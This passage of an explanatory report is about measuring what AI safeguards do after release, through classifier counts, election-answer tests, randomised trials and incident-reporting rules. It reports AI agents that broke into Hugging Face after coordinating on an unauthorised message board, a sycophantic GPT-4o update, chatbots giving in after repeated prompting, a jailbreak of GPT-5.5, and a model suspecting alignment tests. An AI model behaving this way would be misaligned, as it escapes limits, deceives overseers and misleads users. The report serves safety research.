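| The false-alarm rate halves | 90 | 500 | 590 | −46% |
| Harm halves | 45 | 1,000 | 1,045 | −4% |
| Harm doubles | 180 | 1,000 | 1,180 | +8% |

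Only about 8% of the original 1,090 flags are correct. Halving the false-alarm rate cuts flags by 46% without preventing any harm, while a safeguard that halves the harm cuts them by just 4%. Anyone who sees only the total number of flags could mistake the first change for a great success and overlook the second.

The company can correct for false alarms by having people read all 1,090 flagged chats, which would leave the 90 harmful ones. Finding the 10 that the classifier missed is much harder, because they are scattered among nearly 999,000 unflagged chats. If reviewers read 10,000 of those at random, they will most likely find no harmful chats. The company then couldn't rule out that the classifier missed as many as 300, three times the true total of harmful chats.

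### OpenAI's figures on mental-health crises

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis. It gives two rates for each of three concerns and notes that some people fall under more than one.

| Possible sign | Per million users active in a week | Per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 700 | 100 |
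| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 1,500 | 500 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 1,500 | 300 |

In the second row, the user rate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so dividing one by the other would be misleading.

OpenAI stresses that such rare events are hard to measure and that its estimates may change significantly. It also says that a system sensitive enough to be useful will produce some false positives. But the announcement doesn't give the share of flags that were correct or the share of real crises that the system found. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether the true rates are close to the published ones or very different.

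If 100,000 users each send 50 messages in a week, or 5 million altogether, OpenAI's rates in the first row imply 500 flagged messages from 70 users. Two invented scenarios match those rates. In one, every flag is right, and 70 people in crisis send about seven flagged messages each. In the other, the system wrongly flags one message in 100,000. That produces 50 false flags, probably from 50 different people, and the remaining 450 flagged messages come from 20 people in crisis. False flags then make up only 10% of the flagged messages but account for 71% of the flagged users.

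The weekly rates also don't measure how many people are affected over a longer period. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the share over a year could range from 0.15%, when they are always the same people, to nearly 8%, when they are different people every week.

Even with perfect counts, an evaluator would not know whether ChatGPT makes anyone's crisis better or worse. As OpenAI notes, people suffer mental distress in every society. Some may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, so the evaluator would also need to know how they would have fared without it.

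OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT, had sharply reduced responses that broke its guidelines for these conversations. It measured the reduction in three ways.

| Fall in undesired responses | Live conversations | Automated grading of hard test cases | Clinicians' ratings of hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 89% | 39% |
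| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 94% | 42% |

The first two columns compare the update with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of ratings. Since all nine figures favour the update, it very probably brought ChatGPT's responses closer to OpenAI's guidelines, but the estimated size of the improvement depends heavily on the method.

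The figures for live conversations also don't include a starting rate. A 65% fall could mean that undesired responses went from 10% to 3.5% of these conversations, or from 1% to 0.35%. The test results can't supply the starting rate, because OpenAI deliberately chose cases that its models handled badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that error rates on those tests do not represent average traffic.

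None of the three methods measures whether fewer users hurt themselves. Responses can improve a great deal while outcomes hardly change, as with the clinical notes in Nairobi. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with these, so a later change in the published rates could reflect a new definition.

### A disputed test of election answers

Outsiders can't see users' conversations, but they can ask a chatbot questions and check the answers. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The testers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.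 Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to voting questions one time in three, Microsoft Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

*AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes McQue's NPR article, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). It reports Anthropic's objection that the testers had put some of their questions through an API, an interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them comparable.

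The objection is reasonable, because a voter who uses the website may get a different product from the one the testers used. The reply is adequate only if the comparison included enough answers. Suppose Claude is wrong in a third of its answers through the API and a quarter on the web. By the usual formula, detecting that difference takes about 480 answers from each interface. With 50 from each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 percentage points, so two quite different error rates could easily look comparable.

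Both sides were also arguing about test questions. The testers copied theirs word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which is a sensible way to find out what voters want to know, but people may give a chatbot more detail than they type into a search box. Anthropic could sample its logs to check how often Claude gave real voters wrong answers, which the testers can't do. But even Anthropic could not tell from a log whether someone given the wrong deadline missed the vote or found the right date elsewhere.

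As with sepsis, the count depends on the definition. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, found problems in 29% of answers to general questions in English, about twice the other test's 13.9%. But that figure includes incomplete or unclear answers, which made up 16% of all answers. Wrong and outdated answers made up 12%, close to the other test's figure. ISD treated all of that 12% as potentially misleading, while Gardner's 5.9% covers fewer than half of the wrong or outdated answers. The two tests used different questions and not all the same chatbots, so the close match may be partly luck.

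### What refusals and bans leave out

A company whose model refuses a request has a selective-labels problem like the bail court's. The company is worse off in one respect, because it seldom finds out what users did with the answers they got, while the court finds out whether the defendants it releases come back.

Suppose a model refuses 900 requests for help with malicious software. If 5% of the refused users would have used the help to attack someone, the refusals could have prevented up to 45 attacks. If only 0.1% would have, the refusals probably prevented one at most. Students, security staff and criminals can all ask similar questions, so the company can't tell from the requests which percentage is closer to the truth. Both estimates of prevented attacks are too high if some refused users got the same help from another model.

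The number of bans is also hard to interpret. If a company bans 1,000 accounts in one quarter and 2,000 in the next, misuse may have doubled, or investigators may have found a larger share of it. Some of the 2,000 accounts could also belong to people who were banned in the first quarter and opened new accounts.

Companies that count only a chatbot's first reply can also record a refusal when the user eventually gets what they asked for. NPR tested five chatbots by posing as three New York voters with different politics and asking whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, sometimes just a remark that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Google's Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. The election testers call these "leaky refusals".

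OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to obtain a particular response and that its experiment did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a good reason not to treat the result as a rate, but it doesn't excuse the failure, since an impatient voter could easily do what NPR did. Anthropic did offer a rate, reporting that people asked who or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in a one-week sample from September 2026. A rate that low again depends heavily on how Anthropic identified the requests.

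Refusing too often can also do harm, even though it can lower a chatbot's measured error rate. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 voting questions and gets 14 wrong. An update makes it decline the 20 hardest questions, 10 of which it used to get wrong. Its error rate on the questions it answers falls from 14% to 5%, but the number of voters who get a correct answer also falls, from 86 to 76. In Gardner's results, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A test that graded only completed answers would have missed that difference.

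### When the model changes during the count

AI companies update their models far more often than courts revise a risk tool, and the users change too. Suppose users make 1,000 harmful requests in January and the model helps with 10% of them, or 100. After an update, the model helps with only 5%, but it has become more popular and users make 2,500 harmful requests. It now helps with 125, a quarter more than in January, even though it is half as likely to help with any given harmful request.

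A company that reports both the number of requests and the share that the model helped with lets readers see changes in each. But a safeguard that lowers the share can also lower the number of requests, because people may stop asking once they learn that the model refuses. Each answer from a more capable model may also be more dangerous, which a simple count of answers doesn't measure.

The chatbots' behavior also changed during the election test. Over the whole study, they cited social media slightly more often than campaign websites, but in October they cited campaign sites about two and a half times as often as social media. By the time NPR published its article in early November, Microsoft had changed Copilot's election answers and Anthropic had updated Claude's default instructions for voting advice. The published error rates therefore describe versions that voters may no longer have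 been using on election day.

Classifiers and definitions also change between reports. A company that keeps a sample of old conversations can measure the effect fairly easily by running the old and new classifiers on the same chats. If the old one flags 1,090 and the new one flags 590, the change of classifier explains the fall. Publishing both numbers whenever the method changes would let readers follow a trend across reports.

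### What companies have to report

The companies that run AI models hold the logs. European and Californian laws require companies to report certain incidents to officials, but not to publish the rates an evaluator would need.

| Rule | Who has to report | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring and policing | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of fundamental-rights law | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure |
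| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Providers of those models that sign its safety chapter | An initial report on a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents", such as deaths or injuries after a loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

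The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on their performance throughout the systems' lifetime. That would cover many of the risk tools used by courts and police forces, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the high-risk rules, which were originally due in August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

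A company that takes seven months to notice an incident can still meet these deadlines. Under SB 53, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and under the code of practice, the deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

The thresholds also exclude most of the harm discussed here. A false police tip that went to a spam folder injured nobody and would almost certainly not count under SB 53. A chatbot could give thousands of voters the wrong deadline without killing or injuring anyone. High thresholds spare officials from reading millions of trivial reports, but they make the resulting counts a poor guide to common, minor harms.

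Outsiders will see little of what companies do report. SB 53 exempts the incident reports from California's public-records law, although the state's emergency office has to publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. The EU code asks companies to give independent evaluators access to their models after release. This access is useful for tests like the one on elections, but it doesn't show evaluators what users have done with the models.

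### Six days at OpenAI

Outsiders occasionally get to see the logs. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, established that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Outsiders could not have reconstructed this by testing the finished model.

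According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and roughly 700 agents had been involved. If all three investigators had done nothing but read logs for eight hours a day, they would have had about 12 minutes per agent. With so little time, a team has to choose which logs to read or rely on software to search them, and it can miss things for the same reasons Anthropic's first search did.

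The team also started from an incident that everyone already knew about. That is the right way to learn how the agents behaved, but not how often agents do something similar without anyone noticing. To estimate that, investigators would need a random sample of all the company's agent runs. If one run in 10,000 involved an unauthorised break-in, a sample of 3,000 runs would have only a 26% chance of including one, while a sample of 30,000 would have a 95% chance.

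Outside access can also help before the outsiders have read anything. Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed, including the one with the January break-in, while assembling records to share with METR.

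## Study designs for measuring what AI safeguards do

Even a complete search of a company's logs can find only the harm that occurred with its safeguards in place. To measure how much harm a safeguard prevents, the company needs to compare users who have it with similar users who don't. This is technically easy, because online platforms routinely run A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a product. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run at least 10,000 experiments a year. Methods for measuring safety after release are much less developed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, found that practitioners lacked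 trusted standards and repeatedly asked for guidance on methods such as field studies.

### One safeguard, step by step

Suppose a company has built a safeguard that interrupts a chat with a warning when the user seems about to send money to a scammer. The harm is money lost to scams, but the company can't see users' bank accounts, so as an indicator it counts the users who later mention having lost money. But users who saw the warning may be quicker to realise that someone cheated them and to say so, which would make the safeguard look less useful than it is.

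Next, the company decides on the smallest effect that would matter. Suppose the indicator appears in 2 of every 10,000 accounts a month, and a 25% reduction would justify interrupting people's chats. By the usual sample-size formula, the trial needs about 1.1 million accounts per group. The company would then expect about 224 accounts with the indicator in the group without warnings and 168 in the group with them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a provider of that size could run the trial on less than half a percent of its users.

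The company needs fewer accounts if it runs its scam detector in both groups but shows the warning in only one. Suppose the detector flags 10 of every 10,000 accounts, including three-quarters of the users who would lose money. Among flagged users, 15% lose money without a warning and 10% lose money with one. Detecting that difference takes about 700 flagged users per group, which requires 700,000 accounts per group. The company could survey all 1,400 flagged users about their losses instead of relying on what they happen to mention in a chat.

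The company then assigns accounts to the two groups at random. It should keep the chatbot's version fixed during the trial. If it can't, it should log every update and release it to both groups at once, and the result will be an average across versions. Data from one randomised trial can also put bounds on the effect of a model that was not in it, such as a later version, under conditions given in *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025). The paper assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input, which is more realistic for a scam detector than for a chatbot.

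The same classifier has to count the indicator in both groups, and the safeguard must not affect how the classifier counts. If the word "scam" in the warning leads the classifier to flag one extra account in 10,000, the group with warnings will appear to have 2.5 cases per 10,000 instead of 1.5, and a useful safeguard will look harmful. The company can avoid this by deleting the warnings from transcripts before running the classifier.

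Before the trial starts, the company should give its analysis plan to outside researchers and preferably let them run the analysis. Otherwise the company could quietly drop an indicator that gave a bad result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers and outside evaluators agree on access rights before a review begins, so that a developer can't restrict access when the evaluators find something worrying. It suggests giving evaluators the same access as senior staff who do similar work, and settling conflicts of interest and legal protection in the same agreement.

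The plan should also commit the company to publishing the result, whatever it is. If companies tested 40 useless safeguards and published only the statistically significant successes, readers would see, on average, one success that was due to chance.

### What outsiders can run themselves

Researchers outside the company can't recruit a million accounts, so they have to study more common outcomes. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Among 625 users, the scam indicator would appear about once every eight months.

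The group that gave up AI for 14 days became less lonely than the group that gave it up for one day, and the difference remained two weeks after people had returned to AI. The 14-day group also met more people in person, although 84% of participants had mostly used AI for productivity. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. The p-values for loneliness were 0.03 and 0.02, so effects close to zero remain possible. The trial measured the effect of giving up AI altogether, but researchers could use the same design to test a safeguard such as a daily time limit.

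Outsiders can also build their own safeguards. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) made a browser extension that uses a second AI model, normally from a different company, to check each of a chatbot's replies for problems such as flattery or invented facts. Forty-five frequent users tried it for two weeks. Nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour did not clearly change. Even a randomised trial of that size, with half the group given the extension, could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is very large. A trial with thousands of people would be more informative and would not need the chatbot company's permission.

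*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which Reddit users who had posted toxic comments talked to a chatbot meant to change their behaviour. The trial measured six outcomes afterwards, including how toxic their comments were and whether moderators had to act. None differed significantly from the control group's.

### Holdouts, staged rollouts and encouragement

A company can choose who goes without a safeguard in several ways.

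| Design | Who goes without the safeguard | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout group | A small random group, for months or years | Effects that build up slowly | Some people stay unprotected for a long time |
| Staged rollout | People whose randomly chosen start date has not yet come | Effects that appear within weeks | No comparison group remains once everyone has the safeguard |
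| Random encouragement | People who choose not to switch it on, with a random half invited to do so | Optional safeguards | It needs far more accounts |

Facebook has used a holdout group to study its protections against low-quality content. For a random group of users, it weakened some of the rules that push clickbait and similar material down their feeds. According to Sigerson and colleagues, these users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. A one-month test would therefore have led Facebook to think that its protections were making people less active.

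Such reversals are rare. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the two-week and two-month results supported the same decision 95% of the time. But they list changes to content quality among the exceptions. Safeguards may be another exception, because they often take away something that users like at first. Facebook's figures measure activity, so they don't show whether anyone was better off.

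*Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) points out that many companies are unwilling to keep some users on an old model because it complicates operations and makes the product inconsistent. Withholding a separate safeguard while everyone uses the same model should be easier. But a holdout group can still weaken a test of a feature that works between two users, such as a scam warning on messages they send each other. If 10% of users never get the feature, everyone else also goes without it when communicating with them. In a small experiment, the simple difference between groups then understates the effect by about a tenth. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) shows how to correct this error.

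Engineers often like staged rollouts because releasing software gradually limits the damage from a bug. If the company switches on the safeguard for another random 10% of users each week, it can compare users who have it with users who don't for nine weeks, so it could not detect a benefit that takes six months to appear.

With random encouragement, nobody has to go without protection. Suppose an invitation raises the share of people who use an optional safeguard from 10% to 30%. The average effect across everyone invited is a fifth of the effect on those who accepted because of the invitation, so the trial would need 25 times as many accounts, or about 28 million per group in the scam example. The method also depends on the invitation having no effect of its own, but an email about scams might make people more careful even if they never switch on the safeguard.

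These designs work best when one user's safeguard doesn't affect what other users do. That is plausible for scam victims but much less so for people who misuse a model. Suppose each group would normally make 100 successful harmful requests, and a safeguard blocks 20 of them in the treatment group. If the blocked users all repeat their requests from second accounts in the control group, the company counts 80 successful requests in the treatment group and 120 in the control group. The trial shows a reduction of a third, although the safeguard blocked only a fifth of the treatment group's requests and prevented no harm.

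Linking accounts by phone number or payment card would let the company keep each person's accounts in the same group in most cases, but it would not stop people from sharing workarounds. Few people look for a way around a safeguard when only 1% of accounts have it, but more people search and post what they find online once everyone has it, so a small trial may overstate the lasting benefit. The trial would also miss people switching to other services.

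Randomising whole regions reduces the sharing of workarounds between groups, although people can still share them across regional borders. It also requires many regions. If the standard deviation of the regions' rates is half the average rate, detecting a 25% cut in that average takes at least 64 regions per group, however many accounts each region contains. Adjusting for each region's pre-trial rate can reduce that number.

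### The GPT-4o update

A randomised test cannot detect a harm that nobody measures. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had first run an A/B test with a small number of users. It looked at measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, and people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results. The company had recognised the problem by April 27 and began withdrawing the update the next day.

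A larger A/B test would only have measured users' approval more precisely. OpenAI's update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, so OpenAI was partly testing whether the model had learned to get good ratings.

OpenAI's launch process did not include a specific test for sycophancy, and even a modest one might have revealed the problem. Suppose the old version endorses 1% of users' reckless plans and the new one endorses 2%. An A/B test that counted these replies would need about 2,400 relevant chats per group to detect the difference. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B results look good.

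Meta's published tests of its social chatbots also focus on whether people use them more. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes week-long A/B tests of eight new models, seven of which increased engagement. One measure rose by as much as 19.4%. Meta assesses safety too, but higher engagement could mean either that people enjoy a chatbot or that they are becoming dependent on it, and a week is too short to tell which.

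### Harms too rare to count

Some harms are too rare for any realistic trial to measure. If a harm strikes one in 10 million users a year, a one-year trial would need about 2.2 billion users per group to detect a safeguard that cuts the harm by a quarter. The two groups together would include more than half the world's population. A company with a billion users would have to run the trial for more than four years, with half of them going without the safeguard the whole time.

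A trial could more easily detect the effect of a safeguard that prevented every case, but it would still need about 80 million users per group. The company would have to withhold the safeguard from one group for a year and expect about eight people in it to come to harm.

Studies of very rare harms therefore have to measure precursors, which are more common events that come before the harm. A precursor of a cyberattack might be an account getting working attack code from a model. Suppose 10,000 accounts get such code each year, and 10 of them belong to people who will use it in an attack. A new safeguard stops 5,000 accounts, all belonging to curious people who give up after a refusal, while the 10 attackers keep trying until they succeed. The safeguard halves the number of precursor events without preventing any attacks.

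Investigators can look for a link between a precursor and a harm by checking how many known attackers first got code from a model, although that doesn't show that the attackers would have failed without it. Uplift studies address this by comparing how well people do a task with and without AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes them in its research agenda, along with field tests of effects on, for example, users' mental health.

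Researchers can also look at past trials involving more common harms, to see whether safeguards that reduced a precursor to the harm also reduced the harm itself. Sigerson and colleagues report that platform experts generally prefer to learn such links from experiments rather than from ordinary usage data. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, estimates from usage data sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong. But few platforms have run enough long experiments to learn from, and a link that holds for scams may not hold for cyberattacks.

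A company could also use language models in place of human users and test a safeguard on millions of simulated attackers without endangering anyone. However, *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) explains that studying long-term outcomes this way requires a further assumption. The simulated users must behave like real ones in the short term, and that short-term behaviour must also predict what happens later.

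### Withholding a safeguard that may protect people

These trials face the same objection as withholding hospital alerts, that some people will suffer preventable harm. This is especially uncomfortable in the scam trial, because the company doesn't warn people in the comparison group even though its detector has flagged that they may be about to lose money. If the warnings work as hoped, 105 of those 700 people will lose money, compared with 70 in the group that gets warnings.

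A trial can compare two plausible safeguards, so that every user gets one. For example, half of the users could see a warning and the other half could get a checklist for spotting scams. This would show which works better, but not whether either works. The difference between two safeguards is also likely to be smaller than the difference between a safeguard and none. If one safeguard cuts the indicator by 20% and the other by 30%, the trial needs about 6 million accounts per group instead of 1.1 million.

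Researchers can also randomise when each user gets a safeguard. If a company can't launch it everywhere at once, some users have to wait, and a lottery is a fair way to choose them. The case for this design is weaker when the company could protect everyone immediately, because users would then wait only for the sake of the trial.

The size of the trial matters too. A company with 500 million users could withhold the warning from 700,000 and give it to everyone else immediately. If the warning works, about 35 people a month in the trial group lose money unnecessarily, while roughly 25,000 a month elsewhere are protected. If it doesn't work, the company finds out and can try something better. That seems reasonable for scams, especially if an outside committee can stop the trial early. For users at risk of suicide, withholding help is far more harmful, so comparing two forms of help is easier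 to defend.

*Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) argues that because field experiments directly affect participants, researchers are obligated to design them so that society learns as much as possible. By that standard, a trial is hard to justify if it withholds a safeguard from too few people to give a useful answer.

### Catastrophic risks

None of these designs works for studying a catastrophe such as a biological attack planned with AI. The attack's victims could include people in both groups, and nobody would accept waiting for one to happen. A year without an attack is also weak evidence of safety, because even if the annual chance were 10%, nine years out of ten would pass without one.

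For such risks, there is a strong case for relying mainly on pre-release tests and on engineering arguments, which combine measurements of a system's parts into a conclusion about the whole. AI companies already partly do this. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a typical process in which a developer first assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities and then whether its safeguards are adequate. Outside assessors can check both assessments.

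Engineering arguments can be wrong when safeguards fail together. Suppose a model refuses all but 1% of dangerous requests, and a separate filter misses 1% of dangerous answers. If the two fail independently, one dangerous request in 10,000 succeeds. But if one request in 200 uses a trick that defeats both, the success rate is at least 50 times as high.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a single method that got GPT-5.5 to give prohibited cybersecurity help across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. The playbook also shows how much results depend on the tester's resources. In the institute's hacking tests, a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest amount tested.

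Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The evaluation organisation Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform on purpose and found clear signs in 52% of samples that the model suspected an alignment test. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring, but its suspicion makes the result harder to interpret.

Standards for outside evaluators are still incomplete. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how they should test models or disclose results. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, was written for a group of nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to score every model by the same criteria, but it covers only automated tests, not safeguard testing or uplift studies. OpenAI's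 playbook, which does cover safeguards, asks evaluators to report exactly which system and safeguards they tested, what claim the test supports and how they checked its validity. It also asks them to use attacks as strong as a real adversary's. Neither document sets standards for trials with users.

Data from real use can't replace these tests for catastrophic risks, but it can reveal a false assumption in a safety argument before anyone is harmed. A company can send known dangerous requests through its live service and measure how many its filter misses. If the safety argument depends on a miss rate of 1% and the filter misses 5%, the company has to strengthen the filter or withdraw the argument. It can repeat the check every week to learn how long the filter stays effective as users find new ways around it.
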